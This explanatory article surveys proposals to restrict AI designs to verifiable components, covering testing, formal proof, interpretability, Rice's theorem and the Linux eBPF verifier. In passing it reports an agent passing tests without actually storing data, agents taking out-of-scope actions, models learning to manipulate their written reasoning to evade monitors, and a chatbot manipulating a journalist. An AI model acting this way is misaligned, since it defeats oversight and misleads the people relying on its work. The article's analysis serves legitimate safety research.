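# Restricting how AI systems may be built so that their safety can be verified

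## What is being restricted, and what verification needs

A design-space restriction is a rule that limits which kinds of algorithm, component or architecture engineers may use in a system. The best-known proposal in artificial intelligence (AI) is that people should build safe AI only from parts they can read and prove things about, such as written rules, fixed algorithms and explicit probability models. This mainly excludes trained neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. Researchers who oppose this restriction accept such networks, in some cases even systems that rewrite themselves, and seek safety through testing, monitoring or checking what the systems produce.

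Whether a restriction is worth having depends on how much it reduces capability, how much verification it makes possible, and whether developers who accept it can keep up with those who do not.

### Readable and unchanging are different properties

Discussions of safe design often conflate whether people can read a system's parts with whether those parts stay the same after someone has checked them. A transparent system has working parts that people can understand well enough to predict what it will do. An opaque component, usually a trained network, has behaviour that people can observe but cannot explain from its internals. A fixed algorithm is a program that does not change after the check. A self-modifying system changes its own code, weights or learning procedure, either while in use or between versions. There are transparent and opaque examples of both fixed and self-modifying systems.

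| | Fixed after the check | Changes after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | A tax calculator written from the tax code | A readable rule base that adds rules as it meets new cases |
| Opaque | A network with frozen weights that classifies chest X-rays | A network that keeps training on each new scan |

Freezing the X-ray network makes testing it more useful, because hospitals use the same network that engineers tested, though it doesn't make the network easier to read. By contrast, anyone can read each new rule in the growing rule base, but a new rule can interact with old ones, so last month's check does not cover this month's program.

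Medical regulators already work with the second distinction. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration describe "locked" models, which give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. Manufacturers lock a model to keep out behaviour that nobody has evaluated, but a locked model can get worse as its surroundings change. Burgon and colleagues place "adaptive" models between locked models and those that learn continuously. Adaptive models change only in distinct versions, which someone can evaluate one at a time. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that regulators designed approval for a product that does not change. The American remedy is a plan in which the manufacturer specifies in advance how the model may change after clearance.

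Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses of transparency. In the first, a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. In the second, each part has a plain meaning, as when one step in a medical program picks out patients with blood pressure over 150. In the third, people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it always settles on a single solution. A tax calculator with 100,000 rules is transparent in the second sense but far from it in the first. Lipton concluded that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaves open whether logical rules remain easier to read when there are so many of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026)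 caps the depth of its decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, to keep them readable. A restriction that permits rules and forbids networks would therefore also need to limit size to secure transparency.

### Testing, interpretability and proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, on every input the statement covers. For example, suppose a thermostat sets its target to 21 °C whenever the room is below 20 °C, and its owner wants to be sure that the target is then always warmer than the room. Any temperature below 20 °C is also below 21 °C, so a one-line proof covers infinitely many temperatures.

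Suppose a trained network does the same job, and an engineer tests it on 1,000 temperatures below 20 °C. Each time, the target comes out warmer than the room. If the test temperatures resemble those the thermostat will receive in use, and the engineer initially treated every failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* passes and no failures, the chance that the next *n* inputs all pass is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1). After 1,000 tests, the chance that the next 1,000 inputs all pass is just over one half.

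Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the same even odds to hours of operation. Airliners need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion hours. To show that by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for around 115,000 years. Aviation reaches that level of assurance because engineers also examine how they designed and built the system. If that examination leaves them 95% confident that the system has no faults, *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more. Being able to read a system is therefore useful even without a formal proof.

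Interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from its internals, falls between the two. The engineer might find one number inside the thermostat's network that tracks how far the room is below 20 °C, and see that the target rises with it. Such an explanation gives a reason to expect good behaviour at temperatures nobody tried, and researchers can test the explanation too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes causal scrubbing, a method in which researchers replace parts of the proposed mechanism with the values that the explanation predicts and measure how much performance drops.

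An explanation can be useful and still leave things out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict what the models will do, but warns that its measure may not be enough where safety needs a worst-case guarantee. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a proof that a system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful.

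A more realistic thermostat shows how the grades mix in practice. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) started with an opaque controller for a simulated five-zone building. It combined a trained model of the building's heat with a randomised search for good settings. They recorded the controller's most frequent choice in many situations and fitted a decision tree to those choices. The tree for Tucson's climate had 1,646 leaves (end points), each holding one setting. Only one path leads to each leaf, so a program can work out exactly which inputs end up there. An and colleagues used this to check the leaves that handle rooms outside the comfort range. They found 88 leaves in the Tucson tree that failed to set a target above the temperature of a room that was too cold, and corrected them all by editing their settings.

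When the room is already inside the comfort range, whether it stays comfortable depends on the weather. The researchers had no proof that it would, so they used sampling, which put the probability at about 95%. The same readable controller therefore has a proof for one property and a test result for another. The test result also depends on the trained heat model, which predicted each next temperature, so the evidence relies on an opaque component even though the finished controller does not contain one.

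Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, rank ways of verifying a system on eleven levels. Ad hoc tests are near the bottom. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure is close to the top, and a proof short enough for people to read is above that. Interpretability can also help with proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried several proof strategies on 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, and found that proofs tended to be shorter when they used more understanding of the network, but that shorter proofs gave looser guarantees.

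### What a proof leaves open

The thermostat proof does not rule out a target of 60 °C, since a rule that set that target in every cold room would meet the same requirement. The proof would also hold if the thermometer were stuck at 25 °C in a freezing room.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes the general point as *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, which means that the system *M* has the property *P* given the environment *E*. For the thermostat, *M* is the rule, *P* is the specification (the precise statement of what the system must or must not do), and *E* holds the assumptions that the thermometer and the boiler work. For a trained model, Wing replaces *E* with *D*, a description of the data the model will encounter. Engineers build such a model for only some kinds of data, so somebody has to say which kinds the proof should cover, including data that nobody has seen yet.

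Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, name three gaps through which bad software can pass a check. The requirement gap lies between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap lies between the assumed environment and the real one. The evaluation gap is the check's failure to detect that a program breaks a written requirement in the assumed environment. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. In one of their examples, an AI agent was asked to speed up a data store, but the written requirements did not say that the program had to store the data. The agent's program ran six times as fast and failed none of the correctness tests, but it did not keep the values it was given. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could work each one out again when it was needed.

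*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing happening to a formal proof. It discusses OSS-Verify, a project of the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, in which a language model proves that the existing test programs of open-source libraries never crash. In the paper's example, a test program opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But the library compares each request with the total length of the data instead of with what remains, so a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover this bug because the test program reads only once.

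Proof is still useful. According to *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), which deals with software as a medical device, the doubts that remain after a proof have sources people can name: properties nobody stated, assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and the link between a mathematical model and the actual code. A short list of doubts is easier to argue about than an unexplored space of inputs. The list tends to be longer for AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) observes that engineers verify ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the machine, while AI systems often act in surroundings their designers only partly know. Restricting a system to readable parts makes the evaluation gap easier to close but helps much less with the other two.

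### Where a restriction can apply

The strictest version requires every component of the system to be readable or proved, though opaque tools may still help build it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing the networks in finished products with conventional software that engineers can verify. AI tools would write this software or distill it from trained networks.

A looser rule restricts only the architecture of a trained model. The designer chooses a form that people can follow, such as a shallow tree or a short formula, and training fills in the content. The Tucson thermostat is an example, although its tree has 1,646 leaves, so its parts are easier to read than the whole.

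The restriction can also apply only to the part of the system that people have to trust. Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to put little trust in the learned component and to surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. For example, a network could choose a room's target temperature while a ten-line program overrode anything outside 15 to 25 °C, and only those ten lines would need a proof. This works well for a thermostat, but a guard for a self-driving car has to detect other cars, which usually takes another learned component that would also need to be verified.

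A rule may also apply only to a system's output. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that return a witness with each answer, which a simple checker uses to accept or reject the answer. For example, a program that reports that 91 is not prime can supply 7 × 13, and the checker only has to multiply. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, applies the idea to solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical problems. When a solver reports that no solution exists, there is no solution to check, so Philipp accepts the report only if a formally verified checker approves the solver's certificate. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, but nobody has to trust the agents or the solvers. A published list covers what people still have to trust, including the human review of specifications. The work uncovered soundness defects in five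 solvers.

Verification requires someone to say what a correct answer is, which can be difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice, where a formal specification would need a very detailed model of the world.

### Measuring capability cost

Capability cost is the performance lost, or the extra computing or labour needed, because of a restriction. The simplest measure is accuracy, or whatever score the task uses. Restrictions do not always lower performance, although MIRI's post reports a common view that the most powerful methods are often the least transparent. In the simulated building, An and colleagues' tree saved 71.8 kilowatt-hours a month in Tucson compared with the default controller, while the best opaque rival saved 32.5. The tree also needed less computing time, about 0.19 milliseconds per decision against 326 for the same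 rival.

The tree was compared with the kind of opaque controller it had learned from, which was erratic. In identical weather, that controller could choose 15 °C or 22 °C, each with a probability above 10%. Some of the tree's advantage probably came from removing this randomness, which has little to do with being readable.

Labour can far exceed both. Lim and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Explaining networks is also slow, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls labour the most pressing challenge in the field.

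When measuring what a restriction gives up, it is easiest to overlook the tasks that the restricted system cannot do at all. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who has discovered a way to steer rockets and can usually write it down as a program, but cannot write down how they recognise their own mother. An experiment that compares two systems on a task both can perform leaves out tasks like the second, so it can underestimate how much capability a restriction removes.

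### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem establishes what is possible for every system that meets its assumptions, but real systems may not meet them. Controlled experiments measure how much a restriction hurts performance by running restricted and unrestricted systems on the same task, often a small one. History provides evidence from full-scale systems that engineers spent years building. These include expert systems, which reason with rules written down from human specialists, and probabilistic programs, which describe how data could have arisen by chance and let users infer the causes from the data. The historical record covers maintenance and failures, which experiments rarely capture, but it is hard to separate the effect of the restriction from that of the computers and budgets of the time. Commercial systems show what companies choose when money is at stake, but outsiders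 see only what the companies disclose. Whether a careful developer can survive among less careful ones is partly a question about the future, where the evidence comes from models of competition. Their results depend heavily on the payoffs their designers assume.

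## The arguments for restricting designs and for allowing learned components

People demanded readable AI long before neural networks dominated the field. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted in a 2013 MIRI post by Luke Muehlhauser, compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them. She argued that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" so that control stays in human hands. People wrote nearly all AI programs by hand at the time, so she was objecting to obscure code rather than to neural networks, and a hand-written program can still fail to meet her standard.

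The same post quotes Blay Whitby, who in 1996 contrasted hand-written AI with neural networks and with programs that evolve by mutation and selection. Whitby thought the safety problems of search programs and rule bases were tiny by comparison. Engineers can test a network on many cases and learn that it works, Whitby argued, but they will typically never know exactly how. This is still true of large networks, but researchers have since converted some very small ones entirely into readable code.

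### Russell's case for understood components

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the fullest case for building AI from parts that people understand. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI more capable than people could do catastrophic harm, so nobody should deploy one without high confidence that it is safe.
2. Engineers reach that confidence about aircraft and nuclear plants by working out how the whole will behave from parts they understand.
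3. Nobody can do this for a large trained network, because its internal principles of operation are unknown.
4. So developers should build advanced AI from components they understand, joined in ways they understand.

Russell (2023), in *Safe AI*, calls the result "well-founded AI" and gives a small example. A probabilistic program for catching fake accounts encodes the assumptions that an honest person has one login, that a dishonest person typically has about a hundred, and that logins with the same owner nearly always recommend each other after a transaction. The program then infers the likely owners from the recommendations. An expert who thinks one of these assumptions is wrong can find the line and change it.

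Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, reports evidence for the third premise. His research group found that an average player can beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. Strong Go programs are usually hybrids, in which a conventional search explores possible moves while neural networks select which moves to explore and estimate who is winning. The search was understandable, but it did not make up for the networks' blind spot. Surrounding an opaque component with understood ones is therefore not enough if the critical judgments depend on the opaque component.

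The weak point in the argument for restricting designs is that understood components may be unable to perform the tasks required of them. Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, imagines an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds to carry passengers, then complained when the regulator asked for proof that the birds would not eat the passengers. The analogy is persuasive because everybody knows that aeroplanes fly, but nobody had yet built the equivalent in AI, and Russell told the same audience that the alternatives were not ready to replace ChatGPT.

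Russell testified to the Senate that nobody yet had a design template with reasonably guaranteed safety that a law could require, so he did not ask it to ban neural networks. He has instead asked that developers prove their systems will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. This rule would directly restrict only behaviour, but it would also restrict design in practice, because developers could not supply the proof for a network they cannot analyse.

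Some researchers doubt that anyone could prove any sufficiently capable system safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that the only general AI with a proof of lasting good behaviour would be a fictitious one that needs an infeasible amount of computing. Goertzel adds that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Red lines partly answer these doubts, because "does not copy itself" is a much smaller claim than "is safe". But Russell's list of red lines also includes advising terrorists on biological weapons, which is hard to specify for the same reason that harmful advice from a chatbot is.

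### Grown rather than crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put more weight on how networks are made. Their online *Resources for Chapter 2*, which accompanies the chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes modern AI as code that violates many assumptions people make about machines. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody chooses the mechanism it produces. Many different mechanisms could score equally well in training and then behave differently in a new situation, so good scores do not show which mechanism a network has. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like present methods, not that people should write it by hand.

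Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work with AI, reply that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies where it needs evidence. Some evidence for the narrower claim about new situations now comes from a developer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents took actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings, though they did not manipulate people. Their training therefore carried over to the new situation only in part. This supports the premise that training results do not determine later behaviour, but it does not show that the outcome must be fatal, the claim Barnett and colleagues dispute most.

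### Let networks discover and let code run

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro accept that large networks are too messy to verify, but they want to keep what the networks learn. They begin by explaining why networks learn so well. A network is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a slight change to each weight would alter the error, and so improve the network step by step. No such calculation can guide a search through all possible Python programs.

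This advantage matters only during training. After that, the network is just one way of running a calculation. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that developers should use networks to discover algorithms, rewrite the algorithms as ordinary code with a machine-checked proof, and deploy only the code. They expect no loss of performance, because they attribute the power of networks to their being differentiable rather than inscrutable.

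Tegmark's demonstration of the idea is addition. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, a team that includes Tegmark, trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries some numbers (its hidden state) from each step to the next. The network received two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time, and learned to output their sum. The team's program then took it apart:

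1. It recorded about 10,000 hidden states and found that they fell into four tight clusters.
2. Four clusters can represent two bits, since two bits have four combinations. There are 24 ways to match clusters to combinations, and the program tried them all and kept the one that gave the shortest code.
3. It wrote out a table showing how each combination and each new pair of digits led to the next combination, and searched for the simplest formula that fitted the table.

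One bit turned out to be the output digit and the other the carry, as in the method children learn at school. The new output is 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Here is the recovered program adding 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), starting from the right:

| Step | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Old carry | Output | New carry |
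|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs, read from the last step back to the first, give 100, which is 4 in binary.

Finally, the researchers translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added by hand the statements the verifier needed. The published proof is valid, but only for numbers of exactly ten binary digits, whereas Tegmark describes it in an early talk, *Provably Safe AI*, as covering any numbers whatsoever. Ten binary digits allow 1,048,576 possible pairs, few enough for a computer to test them all in moments. The specification also discards any carry out of the tenth digit, so the verified program adds 1,023 and 1 and gets 0.

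The other tasks show more about how much capability a restriction would give up. Michaud and colleagues tested their method on 62 simple tasks that networks had learned to do with perfect accuracy, and it recovered working code for 32. It failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. Some failures came from noise in the hidden states, and others from networks that stored information in continuous quantities instead of neat clusters. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write the code from examples, solved 30 tasks, including 11 that the extraction method missed. A rule that permitted only code produced by one of these two methods would have given up 19 of the 62 tasks, and these are tasks for tiny networks.

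Tegmark and Omohundro themselves raise a deeper worry that a network may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can explain itself in code, and that by then it might be too late. They reason that people can turn some of their know-how into code, but no other animal does this well. They propose having a second AI, with full access to the network's weights, write the explanation instead. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can become code grows with its intelligence.

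Nobody has tested that conjecture on a large model. Other parts of the plan look more feasible than they did in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro listed writing verified code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps. Language models now write machine-checked proofs about existing software, as in Anthropic and Theorem's work on open-source libraries. The extraction step remains unproven, as does the assumption that whatever a large network has learned has a compact form to extract. Tegmark suggests that most of a language model's weights store facts, which could go into a database, leaving a small algorithmic part to verify. The ability to recognise a face or a sarcastic remark may not separate so easily into stored facts and a small algorithm.

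### Constructability

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) propose skipping the extraction and having a language model write the AI directly as plain code, in small steps that people can follow. When the system fails at a task or lacks a skill, the language model proposes a change to the code (a pull request). The change enters the program only if it passes automatic tests, simulations and review. The deployed system no longer learns. If reviewers find that a program is working against its intended purpose, they should be able to find the part of the code that defines its aim.

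Segerie and Gédéon built a modest prototype that recognises one kind of flower in photographs. They divided the job into parts, such as detecting the petals and the disk in the middle, and trained a small network for each. The assembled system was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary small network scored 92%, so splitting the task lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Since the parts were still networks, the experiment tests the value of splitting a task into named pieces but provides little evidence about plain code.

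The language model that writes the AI's code is itself an opaque and capable system. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that quietly misbehaved, and reviewers can miss such tricks even in short programs. Segerie and Gédéon would confine the writing model and rely on review and heavy testing, but they also adopt the working assumption that they can neglect deep deception by the model. Strict coding rules would help somewhat. For example, if every loop must have a fixed upper limit, a simple tool can confirm that no loop runs forever. The restriction therefore moves the opaque component from the finished system to the process that builds it, which is an improvement only if checking the finished code is easier than establishing that a neural network could be trusted in its place.

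### 100,000 rules or 100,000 nodes

That check gets harder as the amount of code grows. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would acquire about ten million concepts, and that coding these at ten lines each would take 100 million lines. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read them all.

Muehlhauser had suggested in 2013 that a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but questioned whether this would hold with 100,000 of each. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and the links carry probabilities. People usually find it easier to read than a neural network. Users can at least ask a Bayesian network how likely a given statement is, but a large rule base may offer no such summary, even though each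 rule is easy to understand.

Rules are hard to check because they interact. Among 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs, which a person could check in under six hours at one pair per second. Among 100,000 rules there are about five billion pairs, which would take 158 years at the same rate, and some faults appear only when three or more rules interact. The number of rules therefore matters less than how many of them can affect one another, which answers Muehlhauser's question. If engineers divided the 100,000 rules into 500 modules of 200, and the modules affected each other only through stated connections, there would be about ten million pairs to check, roughly 500 times fewer.

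Meaningful parts matter as well. Muehlhauser notes that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept need not be clearer than a large neural network. The same is true of the short Python programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted. One of them adds up the last five numbers in a list. An untidy version uses five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and its purpose isn't apparent from the code. After the researchers' clean-up procedure, the program stores five numbers and adds them. Only this second version would satisfy Boden.

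Tegmark and Omohundro's plan can avoid much of this problem because people would not have to read the code, only understand the specification and a proof checker of about 300 lines. That is a good reason to prefer proof to reading at large scale, but it leaves nobody able to notice what the specification omits. Constructability still relies on people reading the code, so the code has to stay modular. MIRI's question is a serious objection to any restriction that limits what a system may be made of, such as rules or code, but not how the pieces connect.

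### Aligning the systems that people build

Defenders of learned components often start from what developers will do. Paul Christiano, who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, argued in 2016 that researchers should learn to align trained networks, an approach he called prosaic AI alignment. He reasoned that developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up known methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. If they do, a safety technique that requires some other kind of system will not protect anyone. He added that existing methods, unlike an unknown future design, give researchers something concrete to study now.

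Christiano's first premise was a conjecture in 2016 and looks much stronger today. Pachocki attributes progress mainly to computing power and treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Russell objects that this reasoning takes the technology as given. In the 2024 talk he compares making AI safe after it is built to making an alien spaceship safe after it lands. He argues that companies chose to build networks and could choose differently. Whether a company could do so without falling behind depends on its competitors. But even if Russell is right that companies should have built something else, Christiano's conclusion still applies, because someone needs to know how to make networks safer as long as people deploy them.

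### Values that nobody can write down

A different argument is that safety itself requires learning. A machine that pursues a fixed written goal can do harm when the goal leaves out something people care about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, and his example is a recommendation system that maximises clicks and learns to manipulate its users. Nobody can list everything people care about, and past attempts to write knowledge by hand give little hope that anyone will. A machine could instead learn what people value from what they say and do. On this view, a ban on learned components would rule out the best available way to get a decent specification.

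Russell accepts nearly all of this and still favours understood components, because learning does not have to be opaque. In his "assistance games", a machine tries to serve a person's preferences while explicitly representing its uncertainty about them. Suppose a garden robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants an old vine cut down. Cutting it gains 10 points if the owner wants it cut and loses 20 otherwise. Cutting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the owner answers truthfully and asking loses no points, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot asks. Anyone can read this calculation, and the robot can change the 60% as it learns.

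To learn from its owner, the robot must still recognise a vine, understand a sentence and tell a joke from an order, and nobody knows how to write rules for these as well as networks learn them. The value argument therefore supports a learned component for interpreting people more strongly than an opaque component for making decisions. Current practice uses networks for both. Pachocki describes training in which an AI judges a model's actions against a written "spec" or "constitution" and rewards those that comply, so networks interpret principles that people can read. He finds the method very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training didn't cover.

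Knowing human values is also different from acting on them. Russell argues that a network trained to imitate people may absorb their goals and pursue them on its own behalf. His example is the early Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist at length to leave his wife for it, even though its training had taught it a good deal about human love.

### Inspecting and adjusting networks

In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued more optimistically that developers should be able to control neural networks better than anyone controls people. They reasoned that parents and teachers shape children's values fairly well without seeing or editing brain connections, while developers can record everything that happens inside a network, copy it, run it through thousands of invented situations, reset it and adjust every weight.

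Russell had already raised an objection to this argument when he told the Senate that networks are black boxes "not because we cannot examine their internals", but because the internals are largely impossible to understand. Michaud and colleagues had every weight of the networks that added in base 3, but their method still could not recover the algorithm. Belrose and Pope can answer that control does not need a full explanation, because training changes behaviour whether or not anyone knows how, just as a parent's correction does. That is true, and it makes access much more valuable than Russell's remark suggests. But developers can confirm the change only in situations they try, and later training can undo it. Pachocki warns that a model whose thoughts are well behaved at first can learn, under enough pressure to reach hard goals, to bend them to justify whatever works.

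Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and that its overall action escapes any description people fully understand, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Yet he treats it as something people can govern by experiment. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, or is likely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, so he argues that being able to check alignment methods by observation may matter even more than the methods themselves. OpenAI has mainly bet on monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning. It has avoided training on that text so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

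One objection is that experiments are only as good as their instruments, and Pachocki reports that this one, the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to combine the written reasoning with monitors that read the network's internals directly. Until such monitors work, he wants developers to scale only as fast as confidence in safety allows, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing shared standards. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

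## What can be proved about written programs and trained networks

Monitoring would matter much less if a program could correctly determine whether any given AI system was safe. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such program can exist. His theorem doesn't rule out proving that many particular systems are safe, and proposals to restrict how developers build AI depend on this.

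### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a given way and others do not, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem applies to what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file, and not to its text, such as whether it contains the word "delete".

The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The program would loop forever if the algorithm predicted that it would stop, and would stop otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the algorithm cannot exist.

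A perfect safety checker would provide the algorithm that Turing ruled out:

1. Suppose a checker can determine whether any given program ever deletes the user's files.
2. Take any program P, and switch off P's own ability to delete files.
3. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, deletes the user's files.
4. The new program deletes the files exactly when P stops, so the checker's answer settles whether P stops.

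The same construction works for any other unsafe action. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied it to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They argued that a superintelligent machine would be general enough to run any program as part of itself, so ensuring its safety would mean solving Turing's halting problem.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Rice ruled out a checker that works for every program, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They added that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. This would be a demanding condition for today's coding agents,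 which constantly write and run new programs. To meet it, they would have to run only programs that had passed some check.

### Building only programs that come with proofs

Such a check is possible if the checker may reject safe programs. It must never approve an unsafe program, but when it cannot tell, it refuses. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. A checker that sometimes refuses safe programs gives up completeness and can keep the other two. (Programs that rewrite themselves face further limits, including Löb's theorem, which restricts how far a system can trust its own proofs.)

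A design-space restriction can use this loophole by requiring developers to supply a safety proof with each program. Checking a finished proof always takes a finite time, even though finding one may not. The restriction also excludes safe programs that nobody has managed to prove safe, so their capabilities are lost.

One way to make proofs easy is to use a programming language in which every program has the desired property. For example, if a language allows only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start, every program in it stops. Such a language cannot express some programs, including its own interpreter, a program that takes the text of any program in the language and runs it. If it could, a programmer could write a program D in the language that takes a program's text, runs that program on its own text and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, D would have to output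 a number one larger than its own output, which is impossible.

This loss rarely matters in practice, because a programmer can cap a loop at a trillion rounds. But even for programs that are guaranteed to stop, no checker can settle every question about what they do. For example, a program can take a number *n*, run P for *n* steps, and print "unsafe" if P has stopped by then and "safe" otherwise. This program always stops, but deciding whether it prints "unsafe" for some *n* requires deciding whether P ever stops, which is Turing's problem. A checker can be sure of settling such questions only if the inputs are also limited in size, so that it could in principle try them all.

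Linux enforces a restriction of this kind on a large scale. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash the whole machine. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes a verifier that checks every program when a user loads it. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two steps. The verifier first examines the order in which instructions can run, looking for loops and instructions that can never run. It then follows every possible path, simulating each instruction and tracking what kind of value each storage slot holds. If a slot holds a memory address, copying it produces another valid address, but adding it to itself produces a plain number that the program may not use as an address.

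Before Linux 5.3 the verifier rejected every loop, so programs had to have each repetition written out. According to eBPF Docs, it now accepts a loop if it can confirm that the loop ends, but it has to follow every round. Linux kernel documentation's *bpf design QA* puts the limit on the instructions it can process at one million. A loop of 100 rounds with 20 instructions and a few branches uses a few thousand of these. Branches can exhaust the limit quickly, since 20 yes-or-no branches in a row create 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths unless the verifier can discard some. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that most programs never reach the limit, but that the developers of Cilium, a large project built on eBPF, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

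As the verifier has improved, this restriction has excluded fewer safe programs. The verifier used to let a program add only a fixed number to an address, but it now also accepts adding a variable that stays within known bounds. Programs that did this could be just as safe before the change, but the verifier had no way to check them. Approval still doesn't show that a program does what the programmer intended. A program that discards the wrong network traffic can pass, because the verifier protects the kernel and has no information about which traffic the programmer wanted to keep.

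### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for AI. They assume a "judge" function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every possible AI whether all its outputs would pass. They therefore want developers to start from a finite set of models and operations with proofs, and to combine these only in ways that preserve the proven property.

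Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. If two programs always stop, running one after the other always stops too. Most safety properties don't combine this easily. Suppose a heating system must never raise its target by more than 5 °C at once. Two components that each raise it by 3 °C both comply, but together they raise it by 6 °C. Someone therefore has to work out safe ways of combining parts for each property, and Melo and colleagues do not do this for any property close to "harmless".

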